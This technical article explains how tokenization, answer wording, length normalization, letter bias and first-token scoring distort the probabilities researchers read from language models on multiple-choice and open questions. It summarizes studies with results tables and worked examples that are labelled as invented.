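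The covering can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Under GPT-2, the covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 sequences, although one of them has 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the *K* most probable groups of partial sequences as they move through the text one character at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method processed about 27 bytes per second when *K* was 8 and about 3 when *K* was 128, yet the predictions were nearly identical. The average distance between the two distributions was 0.00004, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

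Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, shrink the list of token sequences by leaving out non-canonical ones. They work backward from the end of the prompt. For each possible last token, the text before it must have its canonical tokenization, so there is nothing more to search. The number of model runs is at most the length of the prompt times the length of the longest token, and in practice much smaller. On tests that ask a model to fill a gap in code, where the prompt may stop inside a token, the method improved results by 18%.

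Hayase and colleagues reduce the computation further with ByteSampler. Under byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens in it is canonical, which is quick to check. A later character can change the tokenization only a limited distance back, so the covering is a fixed sequence for most of the prompt, with a few branches at the end. For extracts of 100 characters, the plain prompt took an average of 23.5 tokens to process. ByteSampler added 0.72 tokens, while the method of Phan and colleagues added 2.09 when it reused earlier computations and 49 when it didn't.

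These two faster methods are exact only if the model assigns zero probability to non-canonical token sequences, so Vieira and colleagues' sum is safer for text with odd formatting.

*Token healing* is a cruder fix that takes less compute. It removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate one that starts with the removed characters. This repairs the prompt about the kingdom of the blind but fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 splits into "Hello", a comma, " wor" and "l". Removing only the "l" leaves " wor" in place, so the model can't complete the word with the single token " world". Later versions remove several tokens.

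Hayase and colleagues compared these methods by cutting texts off at random characters and having a model predict the next character. They used OLMo2-1B for English and Qwen3-1.7B for Chinese.

| Method | Next character correct, English | Next character correct, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Remove one token (token healing) | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Remove two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
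| Remove four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Removing more tokens eventually makes the results worse. Hayase and colleagues think this is because the model often rebuilds the removed text from unusual tokens. They also checked that converting token predictions to character predictions doesn't damage them. With its ordinary tokens, OLMo2-1B needed 0.85 bits per character of English. It needed 0.87 when ByteSampler predicted single characters, and 6.94 when the researchers read character probabilities from the tokens without correction.

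Someone who only wants a good completion has to do this once. The software can sample a sequence from the covering according to its probability, then generate ordinary tokens from there.

### The space before an answer letter

Researchers often use multiple-choice tests to read probabilities from a model, and it is easy to overlook where the prompt ends and the answer begins. The prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and researchers compare the next-token probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Some end the prompt with a space and read the probability of "A". Others omit the space and read the probability of " A", which is how the tokenizer would normally split the text.

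Putting the space in the prompt instead of the answer can reverse which answer looks more likely. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives " A" a probability of .54, " B" .36 and a separate space .001. After the separate space, it gives "A" .30 and "B" .60. (These numbers are invented, and we assume that the letter ends the answer.) Someone who puts the space in the prompt finds that B is twice as likely as A. But if we add the probabilities of both tokenizations of each text, "Answer: A" gets .5403 and "Answer: B" gets .3606, so A is more likely by three to two. The separate space hardly affects these sums because the model almost never produces it, but a prompt that ends with the space measures the answers only in that rare case.

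*Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization* (2025, not to be confused with Testoni and Calixto's *Mind the Gap*) measured how much this matters. The researchers ran 15 open models on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and normalized the probabilities of the four answer letters to add up to one. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence.

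| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space in token | Calibration error, space in prompt | Calibration error, space in token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | .026 | .005 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | .039 | .049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | .074 | .017 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4% | 57.8% | .203 | .204 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | .011 | .007 |

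All 15 models were more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains on MMLU were at most about 2.5 percentage points, but they moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. The largest gain on any test was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

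Calibration improved for most models, sometimes by a factor of four or more. One exception was the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, which stayed at about .20 either way, although the base version improved greatly. The post-trained version's overconfidence must therefore come mostly from something other than the space, and no choice of tokens for the letter will remove it.

The effect persisted when the researchers shuffled the options, added solved examples to the prompt or translated the questions into five other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the space mattered more than changing the order of the options. When the model reasoned before answering, moving the space barely changed its accuracy but still reduced its calibration error from .064 to .038.

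Replacing the letters with numbers gives the most direct evidence that tokenization is responsible. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both conventions produce the same tokens, and the results were identical. It's best to keep the space with the letter whenever the tokenizer does. This makes the letter's probability more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model would pick the same option in a full reply.

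### Numbers that share a first token

Numerical answers avoid the problem with the space but have another one. Many tokenizers give each digit its own token, so a single first token can begin many different numbers. Imagine a question to which a model gives these answers, each written in digits and followed by the end marker:

| Answer | Probability | First token | Total for that first token |
|---|---|---|---|
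| 7 | .28 | 7 | .30 |
| 70 | .02 | 7 | .30 |
| 9 | .20 | 9 | .20 |
| 12 | .22 | 1 | .50 |
| 15 | .18 | 1 | .50 |
| 180 | .10 | 1 | .50 |

The most likely first token is "1", with a probability of .50, but the most likely answer is 7. Greedy decoding would output "1" and then "2", giving 12, which is less probable than 7. A developer who used the first token's probability as the model's confidence would report .50 for an answer with a probability of .22.

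The first token also hides much of the model's uncertainty. The entropy is 1.03 over the first tokens but 1.63 over the six answers, because some very different answers start with the same token. The three numbers that begin with 1, for example, aren't close to each other. With the capital of France, different wordings had the opposite effect and made the model look more uncertain than it was.

Tokenizers that group digits have the same problem. If a tokenizer takes three digits at a time from the left, it splits 1969 into 196 and 9. The probability of the first token is then roughly the probability that the year is in the 1960s. That may be useful, but it doesn't show which year the model gives the highest probability.

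To find the probability of a numerical answer, multiply the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the number ends there. For "7", this last step excludes answers such as 70, 700 and 7.5. A list of the most likely first tokens doesn't include the probability that the number ends, so users of a commercial service have to request the next-token probabilities after each possible beginning, or sample complete answers and count them.

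### Models that read bytes

If tokens cause these problems, a model that reads and writes single bytes might avoid them. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B into such a model. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, which cover the 256 possible bytes and some special markers, and trained it further on 4.77 gigabytes of text.

In a byte-level model, an ordinary text has only one token sequence, so its probability doesn't have to be summed over alternative tokenizations. Ending a prompt in the middle of a word no longer distorts the model's predictions, because the boundary between two bytes gives no information about the next byte. The space before an answer letter is always a separate byte, so the two conventions for multiple-choice tests, tokenizing the space with the letter or separately, become the same.

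The other two problems remain. The bytes of "mark" also begin "marker", so the probability of the word still has to include the byte that marks its end. Even more answers now share a first token, since "P" could begin Paris, Prague or Pretoria. Nothing changes for numbers, because Qwen's original tokenizer already gave each digit its own token.

Reading bytes can also make truncation harder to account for. English text averages 4.35 bytes per token under the original tokenizer, so sampling software cuts the distribution more than four times as often. With nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$, the guaranteed coverage is .59 for a five-token answer, but about .12 if the same answer takes 20 bytes. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the later bytes of a word are often nearly certain. Zhang and colleagues also have to block bytes that don't form a valid character, which is another form of truncation.

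The conversion preserved most of the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable difference on a test of competition mathematics or on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. However, the converted model scored between four and five percentage points lower on a Chinese exam and wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. To avoid this slowdown, many byte models, such as BLT and Bolmo, group bytes into larger patches for most of their internal processing.

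Zhang and colleagues compared abilities and speed, so their results don't show whether a byte model's probabilities for its answers are better calibrated. Someone who only wants to remove the effects of token boundaries from a model's probabilities doesn't need to retrain the model, since ByteSampler obtains byte probabilities from an existing model with little extra computation.

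## How can paraphrases hide the answer a model favours?

Even after we account for every token and space, a string's probability covers only one wording of an answer. It can therefore mislead us when someone other than the model picks the wording. In the running example, the model gives the meaning "Paris" a probability of .80 and "Lyon" .20. If a test offers the options "The capital is Paris" (.15) and "Lyon" (.20), and we take the more probable string as the model's answer, we will wrongly conclude that the model favours Lyon as the capital of France.

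*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. A *surface form* is one exact wording, and wordings with the same meaning compete for probability.

Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which aren't among the options. Those wordings take up so much of the probability that "Whirlpool bath" can end up below "Puddle".

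They also describe a question about the most populous nation in North America. When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Both examples use the *cloze format*, in which the prompt contains the question but not the options, and the researcher computes the probability of each option's text as a continuation. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), this probability reflects both how likely the text is as an answer and how likely it is as ordinary language, without separating the two.

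### Dividing by a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues correct for the wording with *domain-conditional pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}$$

Here $y$ is the option, $x$ is the question and $d$ is a short neutral prompt that fits the type of task but leaves out the question. For CommonsenseQA, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". They include this prompt because estimates of an option's probability with no context at all varied wildly. The logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, so we can compare the ratios directly. With invented numbers:

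| Option | Probability after the question | Probability after the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | .03 | .01 | 3 |
| Whirlpool bath | .02 | .001 | 20 |

After the question, "Puddle" is 1.5 times as probable as "Whirlpool bath". But "Puddle" is only three times as likely after the question as after the neutral prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" is 20 times as likely, so scoring answers by this ratio selects "Whirlpool bath".

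Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 test sets with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The ratio was the best method, or tied for best, on 63% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model, including a method that ranks options by their average log-probability per token:

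| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

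The ratio greatly improved the score on OpenBookQA but lowered it by ten points on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers on ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which have high raw probability but score lower under the ratio. They think HellaSwag depends more on whether an option is coherent in itself than on whether it fits the question.

To check whether competition between wordings explained the ratio's advantage, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA. In the original test, the task is to pick the cause that best completes "The man broke his toe because". In the reversed version, each cause becomes an opening, such as "He dropped a hammer on his foot so", and the researchers compare the probability of the same ending, "the man broke his toe", after each one. Only one ending is scored, so different wordings can't compete. They report that plain probability then did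 about as well as the ratio had on the original test, and conclude that competition does explain the ratio's advantage.

The paper's results only weakly support this explanation. Averaged over the eight models, raw probability scored 71.9% on the original test, the ratio scored 74.8%, and the reversed test gave 72.7%. Removing the competition recovered about a quarter of the gain, and for the four GPT-3 models it recovered none. The ratio probably helps for other reasons too, but the experiment doesn't rule out competition, because the reversal also changes the text, and "so" isn't an exact inverse of "because".

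### A better ranking, but no probability

A ratio of 20 means that the question made one string 20 times as likely, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to answer with some kind of bath. In the invented case, "Puddle" and "Whirlpool bath" have a combined probability of .05, which leaves .95 for everything else. One model might put all of that on "Bathtub" and similar wordings, while another might put it on "The sea". The meaning-level probability of a bath is then .97 in the first model and .02 in the second, but both models have the same two ratios, 20 and 3.

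We can't convert the ratio into a meaning-level probability either. Multiplying 20 by the neutral probability of .001 just gives back the original .02. Dividing each ratio by their sum gives .87 for the bath and .13 for the puddle, but these numbers depend on which options the test lists and don't match how often the model would give either answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that a proper distribution would require the ratios of all possible strings. This would take far too much computation and would rely on very small probabilities, which models estimate poorly.

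The ratio is sure to rank meanings correctly only under fairly strong assumptions. First, the question must leave each wording's share of its meaning class unchanged. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" always makes up 2.5% of the bath class's probability, and that probability is .04 after the neutral prompt and .80 after the question, then the string and the class both have a ratio of 20. Second, the meanings must be about equally likely after the neutral prompt, because otherwise the ratio favors meanings that were unlikely to begin with.

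Suppose a question raises the probability of "Water" from .10 to .60 and that of "Ethanol" from .001 to .02, and neither has synonyms. Dividing each answer's new probability by its old one gives "Ethanol" the higher score, 20 to 6, although the model is 30 times as likely to answer "Water". Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as a new kind of competition, in which an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low score on each.

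The ratio resembles a measure of evidence. It reflects how much the question supports an answer but not how plausible the answer was to begin with, and a degree of belief depends on both.

### How much can paraphrases hide?

Accuracy can rise for many reasons, so Wiegreffe and colleagues define the amount of competition directly:

$$\mathrm{SFC}(\mathcal{L}, x) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

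Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of listed options, and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ is the meaning class of option $\ell$. The sum is the total probability of other wordings that mean the same as one of the options. With the options "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon", the sum is (.80 − .15) + (.20 − .20), or .65.

Usually nobody can list every member of a meaning class, so we can't compute this sum. But we can compute the total probability $M$ of the listed options, and the amount of competition can't exceed $1 - M$. This also gives a simple test of whether competition could have changed the answer. It couldn't have if

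$$1 - M < P(\text{first option} \mid x) - P(\text{second option} \mid x)$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues give an example in which "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" has .35. The remaining probability is .10, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only .45. In the Paris example, "Lyon" leads by .05 while .65 is missing, so its lead is very weak evidence that the model favours it.

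The bound assumes that no option is the beginning of another. Otherwise, as with "Niger" and "Nigeria", the same probability could count twice.

In the cloze format, the test rarely rules out competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran it on six models. On CommonsenseQA, with one solved example in the prompt, text-davinci-003, a post-trained GPT-3 model, passed on 11.6% of questions, and none of the other five passed on more than 5%. When a model fails the test on a question, we can't tell from the raw probabilities whether paraphrases changed its answer, because the missing probability may belong to none of the options.

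### Listing the options

A more direct remedy is to put the options in the prompt, so the model can use the same wording as the test. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared prompts containing the question alone, the question with a plain list of options, and the question with lettered options, for which they scored the letters instead of the answer texts. The table gives results on CommonsenseQA with one solved example, where guessing would score 20%. OPT 30B is an open base model from Meta.

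| Model | Prompt | Average probability on the options | Accuracy, raw probability | Accuracy, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Question only | 1.6% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| OPT 30B | Plain list | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.2% |
| OPT 30B | Lettered list | 97.3% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | Question only | 13.6% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | Plain list | 93.0% | 79.8% | 76.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | Lettered list | nearly 100% | 79.4% | 77.0% |

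Listing the options moved nearly all of the probability onto the permitted answers in both text-davinci-003 and OPT, as intended. Accuracy rose for text-davinci-003 but fell sharply for OPT, which did no better than guessing when the options were lettered. The smallest GPT-3 base model in the study behaved like OPT.

A further experiment on MMLU suggests why. Showing models the options *without* the question raised the options' total probability from almost nothing to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about three more percentage points, but raised accuracy by about twelve. A high total therefore shows that a model can identify which strings are allowed, not that it can identify the right one.

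Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend lettered options and plain probabilities for post-trained models. For base models, they recommend leaving the options out and using a correction such as the ratio.

Listing the options helps only if the model can use a list, and OPT apparently couldn't. To learn what a model believes this way, we also have to assume that its view of each option isn't affected by the others. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this on Jev, a model that scores options for its users, and found that the scores depended on which other options were present. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option made the scores almost independent of the rest of the list. However, choosing the option with the most probable "yes" was right at most 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% when Jev chose from the list.

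A probability obtained this way also depends on which options are listed. A model may pick the whirlpool bath from four options with near certainty and still be unlikely to mention a bath when given no options. If the options are lettered, the letter the model picks may not match the answer it would write out.

### Adjusting for length

Length normalization divides an option's log-probability by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes, so that short options don't win merely because their probabilities are products of fewer factors. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that counting bytes makes the divisor independent of the model's tokenizer.

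In the invented case, dividing each option's log probability by its number of characters gives −0.58 for "Puddle" (the logarithm of .03, divided by 6) and −0.28 for "Whirlpool bath" (the logarithm of .02, divided by 14). "Whirlpool bath" scores higher only because it is longer. If the option were "Spa", with the same probabilities, its score would be −1.30, lower than that of "Puddle", although its ratio would still be 20.

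Length normalization assumes that each token or character of a good answer should lower its log-probability by about the same amount. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this often works because byte-pair encoding tends to produce tokens of similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an option roughly indicates how improbable it would be without the question. Length normalization may therefore crudely approximate the mutual-information correction without needing a second prompt. Like the ratio, it does not correct for how many synonyms an answer has.

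The adjustment can also raise scores for irrelevant reasons. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating base models, that dividing by the number of characters slightly improved some models' scores on a yes-or-no test because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

The standard is based on a comparison of raw probability, two kinds of length normalization and the ratio on 15 base models. The ratio was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA and for ten on ARC-Challenge, while dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. The standard therefore prescribes the ratio for three tests whose answers contain unexpected phrases, dividing by characters for five others, and no correction for the remaining two. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but the same model's "preference" is then calculated differently on different tests.

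More recent work suggests that length is not the main problem. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) split the gap between the scores of a model's two highest-scoring options into a part that is present without the question and a part that the question adds. In the invented case, "Puddle" leads by 0.41 in log-probability. Without the question it would lead by 2.30, and the question reduces that lead by 1.90, so the remaining lead comes entirely from the wording of the options.

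Cho and colleagues counted a decision as driven by the options when the first part was larger than the second. In Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, this was true of roughly 50% to 60% of decisions in the cloze format and 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options. Dividing by the number of tokens didn't lower these shares, and sometimes raised them. A decision driven by the options can still be correct, since the more common phrase may also be the right answer.

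### What evaluators still use

Most of the results on surface form competition come from models that are several generations old. Stronger models largely don't need the cloze format. Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93.7% with lettered options. But models have to learn to use lettered options. OLMo-7B scored no better than chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores were already informative. Gu and colleagues' evaluation standard therefore runs both formats and keeps the better score.

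As a result, the corrections are now used mainly to evaluate base models, especially small or partly trained ones. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual collection of training text, uses the ratio for several knowledge tests and token length for a story-completion test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the ratio to the same three tests as OLMES. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, divides by length in bytes for base models. For post-trained models, it checks the text of a written reply instead of using answer probabilities.

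In the most recent comparison, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) evaluated 26 models with two billion parameters and three with seven to nine billion at many points during training. They consider a scoring method good if its scores rise steadily during training, differ clearly from chance, and rank models consistently. They compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each choice did better.

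For the small models, the ratio won 66% of the comparisons on scoring clearly above chance but only 18% on rising steadily. For the larger models, its win rate on scoring above chance fell to 17%. Dividing by characters was the preferred correction at both sizes, but only slightly so for the small models. As the models grew, the cloze format's win rate fell from 76% to 61%, while that of lettered options rose from 20% to 38%. Qian and colleagues treat the effect of size as suggestive because they had only three larger models. They also warn that an "answer probability" computed from the ratio can exceed 1.

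Cho and colleagues have revived the idea behind the ratio for a different purpose, which is to measure how much a model's choice depends on the question at all. Their proposed score is based on how much an option's log-probability rises from a prompt without the question to one with it, when both prompts include the list of options. This is the mutual-information correction with the list added to the neutral prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried that version in 2023 and found it less accurate than the one without the list.

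## Does a model's first token reveal the answer it goes on to give?

When a prompt lists lettered options, a single token can express the whole answer, so its probability is no longer split among paraphrases. This allows a popular shortcut called *first-token scoring*, which takes the most probable letter at the start of the reply as the model's answer. Researchers often treat that letter's probability, rescaled so that the letters' probabilities sum to one, as the model's confidence or opinion. The tests of the space before an answer letter also used first-token scoring.

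First-token scoring takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to interpret a written reply. Researchers use it for knowledge tests such as MMLU and, according to *Survey Response Generation* (2025), to simulate people's answers to opinion surveys. But it assumes that the model would start its reply with a letter and that this letter would be its final answer.

### Letters compared with written answers

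Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested these assumptions on six post-trained models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They asked 414 questions from American opinion surveys, each with its options in ten different orders. They compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the written reply, which they extracted with a classifier that was 99% accurate.

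The most probable first-token letter and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smaller model declined to answer about half of the questions, but the letters still have probabilities even when the model goes on to refuse. Other replies opened with phrases such as "Sure!" before giving an answer. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't eliminate it.

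Showing the format with an example could make the first token a worse guide to the written answer. When the prompt contained a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly.

A follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the two methods on MMLU:

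| Model | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Questions on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

First-token scoring made Gemma look only slightly better than guessing, although its written answers were right half the time. The earlier paper gives 41.0% for Llama2-7b-Chat's written answers. Mistral's two scores are nearly equal, yet the two methods gave different answers on a tenth of the questions. First-token scoring can therefore get a model's overall accuracy about right even when the first letter doesn't reliably predict the model's answer to a particular question.

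### Rescaling a small remainder

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was an answer letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the model's answer, since a reply such as "A possible answer could be C" starts with "A".

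First-token scoring hides this by rescaling. Suppose we ask for the capital of France and offer four cities. The model gives the first token "Sure" a probability of .60 and "The" .38, which leaves .02 for the four letters. After either of those openings, it settles on Paris with probability .80 and Lyon with .20. If it opens with a letter, it sticks to that letter. (These numbers are invented.)

| Option | Probability as first token | Rescaled over the four letters | Probability of the final answer |
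|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lyon | .012 | .60 | .208 |
| B. Paris | .006 | .30 | .790 |
| C. Nice | .001 | .05 | .001 |
| D. Lille | .001 | .05 | .001 |

The shortcut gives Lyon a 60% probability, but the model would answer Paris 79% of the time. The rescaled numbers describe only the 2% of replies that open with an answer letter.

The ranking of the answer letters can still be useful when their probabilities are low. Llama-3.1-8B rarely put a letter first, but picking the most probable of the four letters still gave 63.1% accuracy on MMLU. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two cases in which the permitted answers had almost no probability, and rescaling their probabilities worked in only one.

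Reading the forecast from the first token's probabilities failed in one case, where the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, "A" had a probability of almost exactly 1, and the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Forecasts made by rescaling the five numbers' probabilities had an average AUROC of .493, no better than guessing.

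The other case was a confidence score obtained by asking a model whether a proposed answer is true. On MMLU, "True" and "False" together typically had a probability of no more than about one in eight billion. Rescaling the raw probability of "True" against that of "False" raised the score's AUROC from .503 to .660 on MMLU, and from .473 to .860 on trivia questions. A tiny combined probability is therefore a reason to check the score against known answers before using it.

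### Preferences for particular letters

Models also favor some letters regardless of the content of the options. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found this in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

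The bias could come from an option's letter or from its position in the list. To find out which, Zheng's team shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labeled C, and in another test removed them. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. Some other models remained clearly biased without letters, which suggests that position matters too.

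Removing the letters isn't a good general solution because researchers then have to compare the probabilities of the options' wordings, which brings back the problems of length and paraphrase. Removing them also lowered most models' accuracy.

### What the remedies measure

**Permuting the options** means asking the question several times with the options in different orders and averaging each option's probability. Suppose the options are Paris and Lyon. When Paris is option A, the model gives "A" a probability of .89. When Lyon is option A, the model gives "A" .67, which leaves .33 for Paris. The model chooses A both times, but the average probability of Paris is (.89 + .33)/2, or .61.

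Zheng's team also propose a cheaper method, PriDe, which estimates the preference for each letter from a small share of the questions and divides it out of the rest:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(o_i) \propto \frac{P(d_i)}{P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}$$

Here $d_i$ is a letter, $o_i$ is the option next to it, and $P_{\text{prior}}$ is the estimated preference. In the two-option case, the odds in favor of A are 8 to 1 in one order and 2 to 1 in the other. A preference of 4 to 1 for the letter A and 2 to 1 for Paris explains both, since 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Dividing out the letter preference gives Paris a probability of .67, which is what a hypothetical model with no preference between letters would assign. Averaging over the two prompts gives .61 instead.

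These corrections also affect the answers differently. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, compared PriDe with a method related to averaging, which multiplies each option's probabilities under an order and its reverse. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, PriDe made the choices less concentrated on particular letters but hardly changed how many questions got different answers in different orders. Multiplying removed about a third of those changes in answer. It also raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same *wrong* answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Answers changed mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities, so some of the instability that multiplying removes may reflect real uncertainty.

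**Prefilling** means starting the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:" and then reading the next token. With prefilling, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token on MMLU was a letter 99.3% of the time, and the accuracy of first-token scoring rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. But for Phi-4-14B, the share of letters rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so researchers who use prefilling still need to check how often the most probable token is a letter.

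Prefilling measures what the model would answer after a supplied opening, which it might rarely write on its own. It also makes a refusal unlikely. A model that declines half of a survey's questions may still give clear letter probabilities after "my answer is:", but these don't describe opinions it would normally express.

**Summing letter variants** adds the probabilities of forms such as "B", "b", and "B" with a space in front. The total is the probability that the reply opens with that letter in any of these forms. It still excludes every reply that starts with "Sure", and it counts an "A" that is only an article. If all the options start with the same token, as Guo and colleagues found for the numerical options on one model, the first token can't distinguish them.

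The written answer is what a user would see, including any refusal, but a single reply gives no probability, so we have to sample many replies and count their answers to estimate one. Written answers can also be more stable. In the follow-up study, shuffling the options changed Gemma's written answers less than its first-token answers, with average entropies of 0.56 and 0.87 bits respectively. For Mistral, whose first-token answers usually matched its written ones, both averages were 0.52 bits. When the two kinds of answer disagreed on more than half of the questions, the written answers also showed less letter bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

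### Newer models

First-token scoring can still fail on recent models, even when the prompt asks for a single character. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had five models judge which of two responses was better. On 620 difficult pairs, the three Qwen3 models would not have opened with a verdict in both orders for 12% to 49% of the pairs, even with their reasoning mode turned off. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was under 1%, yet the same model rarely opened with a letter in the tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, so the rate depends heavily on the prompt and the task.

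When a judge's reply didn't open with a verdict, comparing the probabilities of the two verdict tokens mostly revealed a preference for the response shown first. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts in the written replies. Yet the choice of method usually changed the judges' overall accuracy by less than one point, because both methods were close to chance accuracy on these pairs. In up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the model, the judge opened with one verdict but then argued for the other and ended with it.

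Models that reason before they answer usually produce their first token before doing any of the reasoning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave nearly all of the probability to one first token, but its solutions were correct about equally often whichever of the 20 most probable tokens the researchers forced it to start with. A high first-token probability is therefore poor evidence that the solution will be correct.

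The model may still have settled on an answer before it starts to reason. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their reasoning and made them choose a letter. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the letter often matched the eventual answer from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the match started near chance and improved gradually. Letter probabilities taken before the reasoning may therefore be informative on easy questions but nearly useless on hard ones.

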